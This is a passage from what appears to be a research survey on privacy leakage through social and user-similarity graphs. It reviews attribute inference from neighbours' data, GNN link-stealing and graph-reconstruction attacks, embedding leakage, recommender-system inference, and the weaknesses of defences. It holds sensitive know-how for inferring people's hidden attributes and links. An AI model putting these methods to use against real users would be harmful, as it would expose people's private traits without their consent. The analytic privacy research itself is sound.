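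All of these controls could be run on the anonymised dataset that Tricomi and colleagues published, but the sample limits what the controls could show. With 739 people from 76 countries, hardly anyone in the graph has a close match in musical taste, and many links must run through well-known hits. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could find strangers who share 20 obscure songs with the target, and their playlists might be much more informative than anything in this dataset. The volunteers also all used Spotify, followed music groups and were willing to share their Spotify ID, and their public playlists may be fuller and more carefully kept than most.

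## Cross-user inference compared with profiling one user alone

The Spotify study could not show how much strangers' playlists add, partly because a listener's own playlists already reveal something about her. What neighbours can contribute depends on what the target's own record leaves uncertain. The two kinds of inference also differ in practical ways:

| | Single-user inference | Cross-user inference |
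|---|---|---|
| Data used at prediction time | The target's own record | Records or attributes of linked users, usually together with the target's own record |
| Who controls that data | The target, as far as the platform lets her hide or delete it | Mostly the linked users, who may not know that she exists |
| Target with a sparse record | The prediction drifts towards the most common value | Neighbours can fill the gap, if the target has any links |
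| What the target can change | She can hide, delete or add items | She can do the same, which may remove some links, but she can't edit her neighbours' records |
| Typical error | She is unlike others with similar records, such as a teenager who loves Frank Sinatra | She is unlike her neighbours, such as a doctor whose contacts are mostly writers |

A party that profiles each user alone can delete its training data after training and still profile a stranger from one playlist, but cross-user inference requires keeping the linked users' records or collecting them again.

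### What neighbours can add in principle

Let Y be the target's undisclosed attribute, X her own record and N the data of the users linked to her. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something already known. For any such quantities,

H(Y | X, N) ≤ H(Y | X)

On average, knowing the neighbours' data N as well as the target's own record X never leaves more uncertainty about the private attribute Y than knowing X alone. The uncertainty is the same only if N reveals nothing about Y beyond what X reveals. An ideal predictor never loses accuracy by gaining access to the neighbours' data, because it could always ignore that data.

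Suppose two countries are equally common, and a model using only a person's playlist guesses her country correctly 80% of the time. Five of her friends disclose their countries, and each matches hers with probability 0.6, independently of the others. An ideal predictor multiplies the odds, which are 4 to 1 from the playlist and 1.5 to 1 from each friend. If four friends contradict the playlist and one supports it, their combined odds against it are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is too low to change the guess. The guess changes only if all five contradict the playlist, which gives odds of 7.6 to 1 against it. Adding the friends' data therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 80.7%.

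If the target instead has one short playlist that predicts the right country only 55% of the time, its odds are 1.2 to 1, weaker than a single friend's. The ideal predictor therefore follows the majority of the friends and is right 68% of the time. The same five friends add 13 points here, compared with less than one point in the previous example.

A real model has to estimate those odds from limited data, and many models weight neighbours the same way for everybody. A model that always followed the friends' majority would be right 68% of the time for both targets. For the person with the informative playlist, that is 12 percentage points worse than ignoring her friends. In the Spotify study, adding the graph also slightly lowered the average score when the model merged playlists by pooling. Even the ideal predictor gets some people wrong, including the roughly 0.8% of targets in the example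 whose playlist points to the right country but whose five friends all live in the other one.

A friendship is evidence about a user's country that her playlist doesn't contain, because people tend to befriend others who live nearby. Similarity edges, which link users who share songs, would add no such evidence if users were independent draws from one population and the model already knew exactly how common each country is among people with any given list of songs. These edges are determined by the target's songs and the strangers' songs, so once the model knows her songs, a stranger's country is no further evidence about hers.

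In practice, data from strangers who share items with a user can still improve a model's predictions about that user. The model may have too few labelled users to learn what each song indicates, as the Google+ results suggested for apps, or its features may leave out the songs, as in the Spotify study. Better training data and features remove these two advantages. Real users are also not fully independent, since a listener may copy a playlist from a flatmate.

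### How much one record can reveal

In 2013 the strongest evidence for single-user inference came from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one person from each group, the paper's model could tell which was which 95% of the time for African Americans and Caucasian Americans, 88% for homosexual and heterosexual men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. These percentages are AUC scores, and finding the members of a small group in a large population is much harder. For openness, a personality trait, the predictions were nearly as accurate as repeating a standard personality test.

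Some of the patterns were unexpected. According to the University of Cambridge, liking "Curly Fries" correlated with high intelligence. Finding such a pattern requires data from many people, but anyone who knows it can apply it to any user who likes the page.

Other attributes, such as income, are harder to infer from a person's own record. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans to predict their income. The predictions had a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual income, so they accounted for up to about 18% of its variation.

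Large language models have since removed the need for labelled users, because they already associate phrases with ages and occupations from their training text. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, built a profiler of this kind on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Despite its name, GraphProfiler has no links between people. It builds a separate graph from each person's own posts, in several steps:

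1. It stores every post as a separate file, so that later steps can refer back to it.
2. The language model extracts entities from each post, such as a job, a university deadline or a money worry, and the relationships between them. Each one keeps a pointer to its post.
3. The program groups closely connected entities into clusters, and the language model summarises each cluster.
4. For each attribute, the program retrieves the relevant part of the graph. The language model makes a prediction and cites the entries it used, which the program traces back to the original posts.

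On SynthPAI, a set of invented user histories, GraphProfiler correctly inferred 86.7% of 700 attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth. On PANDORA, a set of real Reddit comments, it correctly inferred age for 80.8% of 208 users and sex for 88.5%, after Khan and colleagues had removed comments that directly stated age or sex. The scoring was lenient, counting any age range that contained the true age as correct, so these figures aren't comparable with the Spotify scores.

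A simpler method, which puts a person's whole history into one prompt, scored 92.1% overall on the Reddit data, against GraphProfiler's 84.6%. But it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model. GraphProfiler's advantage is that it shows where a prediction came from, typically citing about 3% of the person's posts on the Reddit data.

To test whether those posts mattered, Khan and colleagues picked 30 users from each dataset whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. They deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the graph and repeated the inference. On the Reddit data, success fell from 100% to 73.3%, while deleting the same number of random posts lowered it only to 88.3%. The target can therefore weaken single-user inference by editing a few of her own posts, but most inferences remained correct because long histories repeat the same clues.

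Neighbours' data adds little to the profile of someone who posts a great deal, but it could matter far more for the many people who reveal almost nothing about themselves.

### What links reveal about people with thin profiles

*Unveiling Privacy Vulnerabilities* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the structure of a social network reveals about its users. In the experiments, 10% of users disclose an attribute, and a party that can see the whole network and everyone's other profile details infers it for the remaining 90%. Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested this on two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and on a small network of professional basketball players.

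They first generalised h, the share of a user's links that go to people with the same value. Their generalised homophily ratio for user i is

GHRatioᵢ = P( Zᵢ = Zⱼ | δ(i, j) = 1 )

Zᵢ is user i's attribute value, and δ(i, j) is 1 if users i and j are related in some chosen way. If being related means having a link, the ratio is h. Yuan and colleagues also counted users as related if they had similar local networks, which in practice meant a similar number of links. Two people can then be related even if they are far apart in the network. This captures patterns such as younger and older people having social circles of different sizes.

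They judge whether a relation reveals anything by comparing the ratio with the share of all users who have i's value, much as affinity does for links.

The attack trains two GNNs, one that processes the whole network and one that processes each user's immediate surroundings as a separate small graph. It then averages the two predictions for each user, weighted by that user's estimated ratios. The true ratios depend on the hidden attributes, so the attack starts with constants and updates the estimates as its predictions improve.

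The table compares this attack with simpler methods. The age figures are the percentage of users assigned to the correct age group out of four. The other figures are AUC scores multiplied by 100, where random guessing would give 50.

| Method | Data about the target | Pokec-n age | Pokec-n region | Pokec-z age | Pokec-z region | Basketball players' country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | own profile | 54.0 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 51.3 |
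| DeepWalk | links | 62.3 | 75.3 | 58.8 | 78.9 | 71.5 |
| GCN | profile and links | 65.4 | 81.3 | 66.5 | 82.9 | 80.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | profile and links | 66.7 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 90.0 | 83.3 |

Links alone predicted the attribute better than the user's own profile in all five tests. Adding links to the profile, as the GCN does, improved results by 10 to 29 points. The comparable step in the Spotify study improved them by an average of just under 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. The gap was widest where the profile was least useful, as with the basketball players' country, which the profile predicted barely better than guessing.

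The test favours the links in two ways. Pokec's links are friendships that users chose, whereas similarity edges join strangers. The GCN also had every user's profile during training, while the ordinary network learned only from the 10% of users who disclosed the attribute.

A method that uses links poorly can still be less accurate than one that ignores them. The community method that Mislove and colleagues had used on Facebook friendships put only 34.2% of Pokec-n users in the right age group, 20 percentage points below the neural network that ignored friendships.

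It is less clear how much the second relation, a similar local network, contributes. Using only the GNN for immediate surroundings lowered performance by 1 to 4 points. But that GNN also uses the neighbours' profiles, so it may rely on them rather than on the shape of the network. The number of friends is also a fact about the target herself, so a rule such as "people with many friends tend to be young" is single-user inference.

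Yuan and colleagues also propose a defence for anyone who wants to publish a network. A neural network assigns each edge a probability of staying in the published version. Its training balances making the attack fail, bringing every user's ratios close to the population share, and keeping as many edges as possible. This distorts the number of edges per user much less than random deletion does.

But the protection is modest. On Pokec-n, AttriInfer's accuracy for age fell from 64.8% on the original network to 62.0% on the altered one, compared with 63.9% after random deletion. Even after the defence, AttriInfer was 8 percentage points more accurate than the neural network that used only profiles.

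### Predicting someone from her contacts' posts

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) examined whether contacts' data could be enough when there is no record of the target. They collected almost 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most, then estimated how well the contacts' earlier posts could predict a user's next word.

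They didn't build a predictor. They estimated the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits, from how often text repeats:

h = N log₂ N / Σ Λᵢ

Here h is an entropy, not the share of matching links, N is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of words starting at word i that has not appeared before. The more a person repeats herself, the longer these runs are and the smaller h becomes. To measure what a contact reveals, the researchers looked for the user's runs in the contact's earlier posts instead of the user's own posts. They then used Fano's inequality to convert h into an upper limit on the accuracy of any prediction method.

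The ceiling on prediction accuracy averaged about 53% using a user's own past posts, and the posts of eight or nine contacts were enough to match it. Bagrow and colleagues then fitted a curve to estimate the ceiling as the number of contacts grows. It levelled off at 60.8% with contacts alone and 64.0% with the user's own posts as well. Since 60.8 is 95% of 64.0, they conclude that a platform may keep 95% of the achievable accuracy after someone deletes her account.

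The 95% figure includes what anybody's posts would reveal, because all English text repeats common phrases. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with random users, or with random posts from the same hours, the ceiling still reached 51.2%. Real contacts add 9.6 points, and real contacts combined with the user's own posts add 12.8. By this rough measure, contacts provide three quarters of what is specific to the user, which is still a large share but less than 95%.

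The study also concerns words rather than attributes, and its ceilings are upper bounds on accuracy, not results anyone has achieved. Bagrow and colleagues point out that contacts might write differently once the user left. The contacts are people the user talks to, so the result is weak evidence about strangers who like the same songs.

Contacts with many ties of their own revealed less about the user than contacts with few. Contacts who often mentioned the user revealed more, but how often she mentioned them made almost no difference. What a contact reveals therefore depends largely on behaviour the user doesn't control.

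The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study by Chen and co-workers that compared a person's friends with people who visited the same places but were not the person's friends. Friends were better predictors overall, but in some cases a large enough group of these strangers did better than a few friends.

### Unusual neighbours

A neighbour vote fails when the target differs from the people around her. *Information Exposure From Relational Background Knowledge on Social Media* (Liu, Singh and Tian, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose contacts include three writers, two doctors and a teacher, so the vote picks "writer".

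Their alternative uses the contacts as training data. For each of 257 Twitter users, they found a closely connected community around the user, averaging 84 people, and trained a small model on the members' posts and profiles. They then applied the model to the target's own posts and profile to choose among the attribute values found in the community. A doctor who writes about patients can therefore be classified as a doctor even if her community has more writers than doctors.

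| Attribute | Vote of the community | Model trained on the community |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Occupation | 41.5% | 53.3% |
| Age group | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Gender | 69.3% | 66.9% |

The model did better for country and occupation, where communities were more mixed, but no better for age and gender. These results show that a target's own record can correct a misleading vote. Liu and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained on Twitter users in general, so the results do not show that people close to the target make better training data than other users.

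The experiment also shows that extra data can make a real model less accurate. Many community members did not disclose the attribute, so the researchers inferred it for them and added those guesses to the training data. Accuracy fell for all four attributes, and for country it fell from 92.6% to 87.2%. The guesses came from data the researchers already had, so they added errors but no new information, and an ideal predictor would have ignored them.

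### Learning from one network and predicting in another

The methods described so far need some users in the target's network to disclose the attribute. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) drops this requirement. The attacker has a released network that hides everyone's sensitive attributes and a different network, the auxiliary graph, that includes them. Auxiliary graphs can come from research archives, data brokers or leaks. The attacker never queries anyone else's model, so companies have no trace of the attack to detect.

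Taipan infers several attributes at once. It measures which attributes are related in the auxiliary graph, then trains a set of GNNs, some shared by all attributes, some by related ones, and some specific to one attribute. Each GNN has a small set of extra parameters that adapt it to its task. To adapt to the target network, Taipan freezes the GNNs and retrains only these parameters, using the auxiliary graph and its most confident predictions for the target users. For the remaining users, it moves each user's representation towards the average of a group it resembles.

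Song and Palanisamy tested it on the two Pokec samples and on two financial datasets, German and Credit, which are user-similarity graphs that link bank customers with similar records. The table gives results with one type of GNN when the auxiliary and target graphs came from the same dataset but shared no users.

| Dataset | Average AUC (× 100) | All attributes right | All right by guessing from frequencies |
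|---|---|---|---|
| German | 72.6 | 60.0% | 26.0% |
| Credit | 61.9 | 53.8% | 41.6% |
| Pokec-n | 77.2 | 56.7% | 21.7% |
| Pokec-z | 80.5 | 56.3% | 18.4% |

Performance dropped when the two graphs differed. With Pokec-n as the auxiliary graph and Pokec-z as the target, Taipan's average AUC was 65.8, compared with 73.0 from training a separate model for each attribute. With Credit as the auxiliary graph and German as the target, its AUC was between 50.8 and 54.3 depending on the GNN, which is close to guessing. These scores don't support Song and Palanisamy's description of the attack as effective even in this case. Patterns seem to carry over far better between samples of one platform's users than between unrelated networks.

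The study does not show how much the links contribute, because every trained baseline uses a GNN and none uses only the target's own non-sensitive features. Its test of differential privacy suggests that those features matter. The researchers replaced the released network with a synthetic one built under a very strict privacy setting, which mostly removes edges. On Pokec-z the average AUC fell only from about 80 to 74, as would be expected if much of the signal came from features that the synthetic network still contained.

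On Credit, the same setting cut the average AUC to 51, so the protection nearly worked. Song and Palanisamy still count it as a failure, citing an average F1 of 79.5%. But guessing from frequencies already gives an F1 of 72% on this dataset because its attributes are so unevenly distributed.

### When neighbours add most, and when they add nothing

Neighbours' data is most useful when the target's own record is sparse. In Liu and colleagues' Twitter data, the model predicted country more accurately for people who posted little than for people who posted a lot. Posting less did not protect these users, because their contacts' data was still available.

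Sparse data also affects the links themselves when a graph connects users by shared items. A friendship link exists even if the person posts nothing, but a nearly empty record provides little basis for linking a user to others by similarity. The most exposed users in a similarity graph may be those with only a few rare items.

Suppose six people in a database have the same obscure song, and the five who disclose their country all live in Brazil, home to 3% of users. Five users picked at random would all be Brazilian about once in 41 million tries, so the sixth person very probably lives there too, or at least has a strong connection to the country. A general model with one weight per song would hardly use this evidence, because such models usually keep a weight close to zero until there are many examples, to avoid learning from coincidences. The general model does better with a hit that has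 50,000 listeners, because it has plenty of examples to learn from, while linking all the listeners gives each of them roughly the same average.

Homophily affects inference as much as the number of links does. In Song and Palanisamy's experiments, Taipan was right more often about users with many links and about users whose neighbours shared their attributes. *Unveiling the Role of Message Passing in Dual-Privacy Preservation on GNNs* (2023) similarly finds, by mathematical analysis, that a GCN-style update adds more to the leakage when a network's links are more biased. Luan and colleagues caution that GNNs can also leak private attributes in networks with lower homophily.

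Neighbours' data add nothing when the target's neighbours share her private attribute only as often as chance would predict, or when nearly everyone is linked to everyone else. They also add nothing when they only repeat what her own record shows. If her playlists are full of songs that only Norwegians play, the songs alone already suggest that she is Norwegian, and finding twenty Norwegians who play them only confirms it. Neighbours could help if her playlists suggested the wrong nationality, but data from people who play the same songs would usually suggest the same wrong one. Her friends' data are more likely to correct the mistake, because she didn't meet her friends through her taste in music.

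## What outsiders can learn from a trained graph model

In the experiments described so far, whoever inferred an attribute had other people's records. An outsider sees only a trained model's output, which may be a predicted class, an embedding (a node's representation) or a list of recommendations. A GNN computes all of these partly from neighbours' data, so they may reveal who is linked to whom, what a user's neighbours like, or what somebody bought.

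### Similar outputs suggest a link

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced link stealing, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to infer which nodes are linked in the graph it was trained on. The paper's example is a social network that hires a company to detect fake accounts with a GNN and sends the company the model's predictions for debugging. The company then has class probabilities for each account but no list of friendships.

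The attack works because averaging tends to make the outputs of linked nodes similar, since each node takes in the other's features and often those of shared neighbours. In the five-listener example, after one averaging step, the scores of linked pairs differ by at most 0.67 and those of unlinked pairs by at least 1.00. Anyone who saw only the five scores could reconstruct the graph by linking every pair whose scores differ by less than a cut-off between those values. The starting scores would not have allowed this, because U2 and U5 are linked but began at +1 and −1.

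In a user-similarity graph, a recovered link reveals shared behaviour. For example, suppose a graph links users who have at least two songs in common, and user U1 has only two songs, p and a. Someone who can see U1's playlist and recovers a link between U1 and U2 learns that U2 has both songs, even if U2's playlists are private.

The simplest version of the attack only compares the model's outputs. It reached an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer, a network of research papers linked by citations, but only 0.635 on the chemical dataset ENZYMES. He and colleagues also tested attackers who had the nodes' attributes, some of the true links, or a separate graph to practise on. Knowing some true links helped most, and an attacker who knew half of them reached 0.882 on ENZYMES.

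Much of this success is possible without the model. Comparing the words in the Citeseer papers gave an AUC of 0.878, and on six of the eight datasets, comparing the nodes' own attributes worked better than comparing the model's outputs. All eight datasets were citation or chemical graphs, so the results are only indirect evidence about users.

### High scores and false links

An attack with a high AUC can still produce many false links. With one automatic method of choosing the cut-off, the attack on Citeseer found 99.1% of the links with a precision of 78.8%, in a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs. The full graph has about 5.5 million possible pairs and fewer than 5,000 links, so the same cut-off would produce roughly 1.5 million false links and 4,600 true ones. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer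 false links but miss more true ones.

Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2025) note in *GNNBleed* that most randomly chosen unlinked pairs are far apart in the graph and so are easy to rule out. They used a harder test, comparing each target's neighbours with the nodes exactly two hops away. Attacks that infer links from similar outputs had an F1 score of only about 0.2 on seven datasets, including social networks from LastFM and Twitch.

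Their own attack measures influence instead. The attacker controls a few nodes attached to the two nodes in question, changes the features of one, and observes how much the predictions for the others change. The effect of a change usually weakens with each hop, so a strong response suggests that the two nodes are close. Some GNNs give certain neighbours more weight, which distorts the response, so the attack compares it with the response of a node at a known distance to correct for the distortion. When nothing else in the graph was changing, the attack's F1 was generally above 0.8 and its AUC was at least 0.96 on every dataset, for four types of GNN.

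Those F1 scores rely on a cut-off set from the true number of links. With a cut-off based on a fifth of each target's links, the attack on a GCN trained on LastFM data still had 99% precision but found only 65% of the links. Changes made by other users also interfere with the attack, so Song and colleagues developed a second version for changing graphs, which compares the pattern of the responses instead of their size. Its F1 scores reached 0.8 but fell to about 0.4 when the target's surroundings changed fastest.

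The attack also assumes that the attacker can create links to chosen nodes, for example by sending a friend request or booking an appointment. In a user-similarity graph, the service computes the links from shared items, so an attacker would have less direct control over them.

A theoretical result helps explain why similarity attacks can have a high AUC and still confuse nearby nodes. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, studied random graphs with n nodes, in which each node has at most about log n neighbours on average. They proved that, with enough features, comparing embeddings finds every link, even if the features are random and unrelated to the links. The share of unlinked pairs that the attack wrongly flags is at most

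(C log n)^(2L) / n

where L is the number of layers and C is a constant. This share shrinks towards zero as the graph grows, so the AUC approaches 1. But each node has almost n unlinked partners, so the bound still allows about (C log n)^(2L) false links per node. In a large graph, that is more than the number of true ones.

Wu and colleagues proved that on dense graphs made up of groups, the attack keeps making errors however large the graph is. It may reveal only that two nodes there belong to the same group, but that could be enough to infer attributes. For example, an attacker with the embeddings from a dense similarity graph might not be able to tell which listeners share songs, but could still place a listener in a group that lives mostly in Brazil.

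### Reconstructing the graph with access to the model

An attacker with white-box access to a trained model can try to recover the whole graph at once. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, start with a guessed graph and run the model on it. They compare its representations, layer by layer, with whatever the model's owner has released, such as embeddings or predictions. They then adjust the guessed links to reduce the mismatch and repeat. In tests on nine datasets, this method recovered links better than an earlier white-box attack and an average of simple similarity scores.

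They also measured how well each kind of data reveals links when an attacker simply assumes that similar nodes are linked. The table gives AUC scores for a two-layer GCN on five of the datasets, along with each graph's edge homophily.

| Graph | Homophily | Node features | Internal representations | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
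| Polblogs (political blogs) | 0.91 | none | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Texas (web pages) | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

On Cora and Citeseer, the papers' words revealed the links better than anything from the model. Combining the words with the papers' topics gave 0.85 on Cora and 0.91 on Citeseer, and averaging in the model's representations and predictions didn't improve either score.

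On the web pages, linked nodes usually belong to different classes, so the assumption that similar nodes are linked fails. An attacker who knew that linked pages are usually less alike than unlinked ones could reverse the ranking and turn the score of 0.27 into 0.73. Zhou and colleagues apply a related idea to such graphs, in a version of their attack that favours links between nodes with different predicted classes.

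Leakage also depends on the type of GNN. GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, and its predictions on Cora and Citeseer were no better than guessing at revealing the links. The main limit on the attack is that it needs the model's trained parameters, which a company offering only predictions would not disclose.

### What embeddings reveal about attributes

Embeddings contain more detail than predicted classes, and companies may share them with partners or use them in several products. An attacker can infer an attribute from them by training a classifier on the embeddings of users whose attribute is known, as Duddu and co-workers did in an experiment. The method works only if the known users resemble the targets and both groups' embeddings come from the same model or very similar ones.

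An embedding can also expose a neighbour's data directly. Suppose a one-layer model with no learned weights averages U1's share of Portuguese-language songs (0.2) with those of her two neighbours, U2 (0.6) and U3 (0.7), giving her an embedding of 0.5. Someone who has this embedding and knows U1's own share and number of links can work out that her neighbours' shares add up to 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. If they also know that U2's share is 0.6, then U3's must be 0.7. Real embeddings mix many features through learned weights, so the calculation is rarely this easy, but they still depend on the neighbours' data.

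Compressing an entire graph into one embedding doesn't remove the information either. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can infer properties such as the number of nodes and links from these embeddings with up to 89% accuracy. An attacker can also tell whether a graph contains a particular smaller graph, with an AUC of up to 0.98. A third attack reconstructs graphs with similar overall statistics, but it works only for graphs with tens of nodes because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes. The data were proteins and molecules, so these results do not show that an outsider can infer a person's age.

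### Imputation or inference

When an attack on a model succeeds, part of the success may come from what the attacker could have guessed without the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares two attackers who know the same things about a person but not the private attribute. One imputes it, choosing the most probable value given the known attributes, based on other data from the same population. The other can also use a model trained on records that include that person's. Only the difference between their results measures what the model leaks.

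The test used hospital records from Texas. Each method selected the 100 patients it ranked most likely to be Hispanic, and the table gives the share who actually were.

| Records the attacker already has | Imputation | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Access to the model's parameters doubles the share of correct picks for an attacker with 50 records, because the model has already learned population patterns that the attacker hasn't. With 5,000 records, the model hardly helps. Jayaraman and Evans found that earlier attacks were about as successful on people outside the training data as on people in it. They still consider this a privacy risk, since an attacker who learns about the population from a model can make more accurate inferences about individuals. In their experiments, white-box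 attacks also reliably identified some patients whom imputation would have missed.

In *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about GNNs. They hid an attribute of 100 nodes in the data used to train a two-layer GCN and compared two ways of filling it in. One, called feature propagation, starts with random values and repeatedly updates them from the neighbours' values, much as in the score table for the five listeners. The other also submits the resulting guesses to the model, keeps the guess that produces the most confident prediction, and repeats until every missing value is set. They also ran versions of both that use random guesses instead of feature propagation.

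For yes-or-no attributes, the methods that didn't use the model did better by at most 4% when the attacker knew none of the sensitive values. When the attacker knew half of them, querying the model improved on feature propagation, with a 21% gain on Cora. (The paper's conclusion instead attributes a gain of up to 21% to knowing half the values.) For numerical attributes, the results varied by dataset. Feature propagation with queries consistently had the lowest error on PubMed but the highest on LastFM, where random guesses with queries did best. An extra experiment on the Texas hospital records also found that the model's output could help significantly.

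Olatunji and colleagues conclude that querying a GNN generally reveals no more than filling in missing values does. That is a fair summary for yes-or-no attributes, but the feature propagation baseline was weak when the attacker knew no sensitive values. As they describe it, feature propagation averages each attribute separately, so it then had only random values to spread and could not use patterns such as a link between income and age. If methods that amount to guessing beat the attack, the attack may be poor. The result therefore shows that these queries revealed little, and a better attack might reveal more.

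### What a baseline needs when the graph is private

For tabular data, an imputation baseline needs the target's known attributes and some other people's records. For a GNN, the researcher must also decide whether to give the baseline the graph's links. A baseline with the true links already has information that the model might leak. If the baseline lacks them, the model may appear to leak information only because it can use the graph.

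A fair test would compare the attack with three baselines:

- A model that uses only the target's own known data.
- One that also uses links rebuilt from public data.
- One that uses the true links.

The gap between the attack and the second baseline measures the combined effect of the service's private links and trained weights. The gap between the attack and the third baseline roughly measures what the weights add when the attacker already has the graph. All three baselines should use the same labelled users as the attacker.

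The second baseline matters most for user-similarity graphs, because anyone who can see enough playlists can compute many of the links. Olatunji and colleagues similarly linked each node to those with the most similar features. For yes-or-no attributes, querying the model with these rebuilt links worked better than querying it with the true ones on every dataset except Facebook. For numerical attributes, the true links generally worked better. When the links are friendships that nobody can rebuild from public data, the service's private graph can reveal more.

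A test must also state which links the model uses when it answers a query. In He and colleagues' setting, the outsider submits only a node's identifier and the model uses its own stored graph. In other systems, the person making the query supplies the links. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, found that changing these links can significantly change a trained model's output for the same node, and that it changes how easily an attacker can tell whether the node was in the training data. A test that uses one set of links may therefore overstate or understate the risk from an attacker who has another.

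### Leakage through recommendations

Many people see recommendations, some of them public, but never see a GNN's predictions or embeddings. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that changes in lists such as "customers who bought this item also bought" can reveal individual purchases. These lists are based on how often people who bought one item also bought another, so one person's purchase can raise an item on several lists at once.

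Suppose U4 adds song b. The number of listeners who have both b and p rises from two to three, and the number with both b and c rises from one to two. The number with both b and a doesn't change. Someone who already knows that U4 has p and c can guess that she has just added b. But U5 also has p and c, so they couldn't rule out U5 without knowing U5's songs. The change involving c is better evidence because everyone has p. Real systems are much noisier because each update reflects hundreds or thousands of transactions.

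Calandrino and colleagues tested the method on several services:

- **Hunch**, a recommendation site, gave all its users the full table of how strongly pairs of items went together. The method inferred a third of the test users' secret answers to the site's questions without an error.
- **LibraryThing**, a book site, published lists of related books. The method made 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or six at 90%.
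- **Netflix** ratings served as data for a simulated recommender. The method inferred 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users at 90% accuracy.

All of these tests assume that the attacker already knows some of the target's items, for example from public reviews. The method works best for people with unusual tastes and for less popular items, unlike ordinary prediction, which works best for typical people. It reveals items rather than attributes, but an item can be evidence of an attribute. For example, a song popular only in Norway can suggest that a listener lives there.

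The paper also describes an attack on recommenders that suggest items from similar users, as those built on a user-similarity graph do. An attacker creates fake accounts that imitate the part of the target's record the attacker knows. If the system treats the target as a neighbour of these accounts, it may recommend items from the rest of the target's record. The attack is harder when recommendations mix many people's activity. For instance, Meta's recommendations from a cluster's shared list would not show which member engaged with an item.

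Research on newer recommenders has concentrated on membership inference, which tests whether particular data were used in training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a user's whole history, a single interaction, such as one purchase, and a social link. Inferring a single interaction can reveal the most specific behaviour, but it is difficult because the attacker must separate its effect from those of the user's other interactions.

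Graph-based recommenders such as LightGCN make it harder to tell whether a user's data were used in training, since one user's interactions also affect what others receive. Two people with similar histories may get similar recommendations even if the training data include only one of them, and popular items appear on many lists regardless. When an attacker sees recommendations that closely match a user's known tastes, the match may therefore come from similar users' data rather than the target's own.

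The way researchers choose test users can also exaggerate an attack's success. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) criticises earlier studies for counting every user with a history as part of the training data and everyone else as a new user with no interactions. An attack can then succeed just by distinguishing users with a history from those without one. The paper instead compares the recommendations a user receives with a reference set, taking into account how well each fits the user's history. It applies this method to hybrid recommenders, which combine users' interactions with descriptions of the items or users.

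## Why one person's privacy choices do not cut the links

Someone who wants to hide her country can leave it off her profile, make her playlists private, take down a song that might reveal it, or close her account. These steps change only her own record, but the prediction also depends on other people's records.

### What the target can change

In the five-listener example, U1, U2 and U3 live in Brazil, and U4 and U5 live in Norway. Only U1 hides her country. Her two songs are the hit p, which all five listeners have, and song a, which U2 and U3 also have. The table shows the effect of each of her choices under two methods. The first is a single round of averaging on the graph that links listeners with two songs in common, where a positive score means Brazil. The second is the first round of Gong and Liu's vote spreading, with all votes passing through songs.

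| U1's choice | Averaging score | Votes for Brazil / Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Hide her country only | 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.20 |
| Also remove song a | 0 (no links) | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Remove song p instead | 0 (no links) | 0.67 / 0 |
| Hide the whole record | 0 (no links) | no votes |

If U1 hides her country, every link stays in place, so both methods still infer Brazil. If she removes song a, both methods fail. Removing the hit cuts her links in the first graph, where a link requires more than one shared song, but it tilts the vote further toward Brazil, because only the hit connected her to the Norwegians. To choose the right song, U1 would have to know who else has it and where they live, which only the graph holder knows.

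Removing the wrong song can even help the predictor. Suppose U2 hides her country and U1 discloses hers. Song b links U2 to U5 in Norway, which keeps U2's score down at 0.25. If U2 removes b, the misleading link disappears and her score rises to 0.67.

Links are much harder to break for a listener with a long list of songs. If the graph links users who share at least two songs, a listener who has eight in common with a stranger must remove seven to break that one link, and then work on her other links. If the graph instead links each user to the k most similar users, removing songs only changes who her neighbours are. Long records also tend to repeat the same clues, as Khan and colleagues' deletion test on Reddit comments showed.

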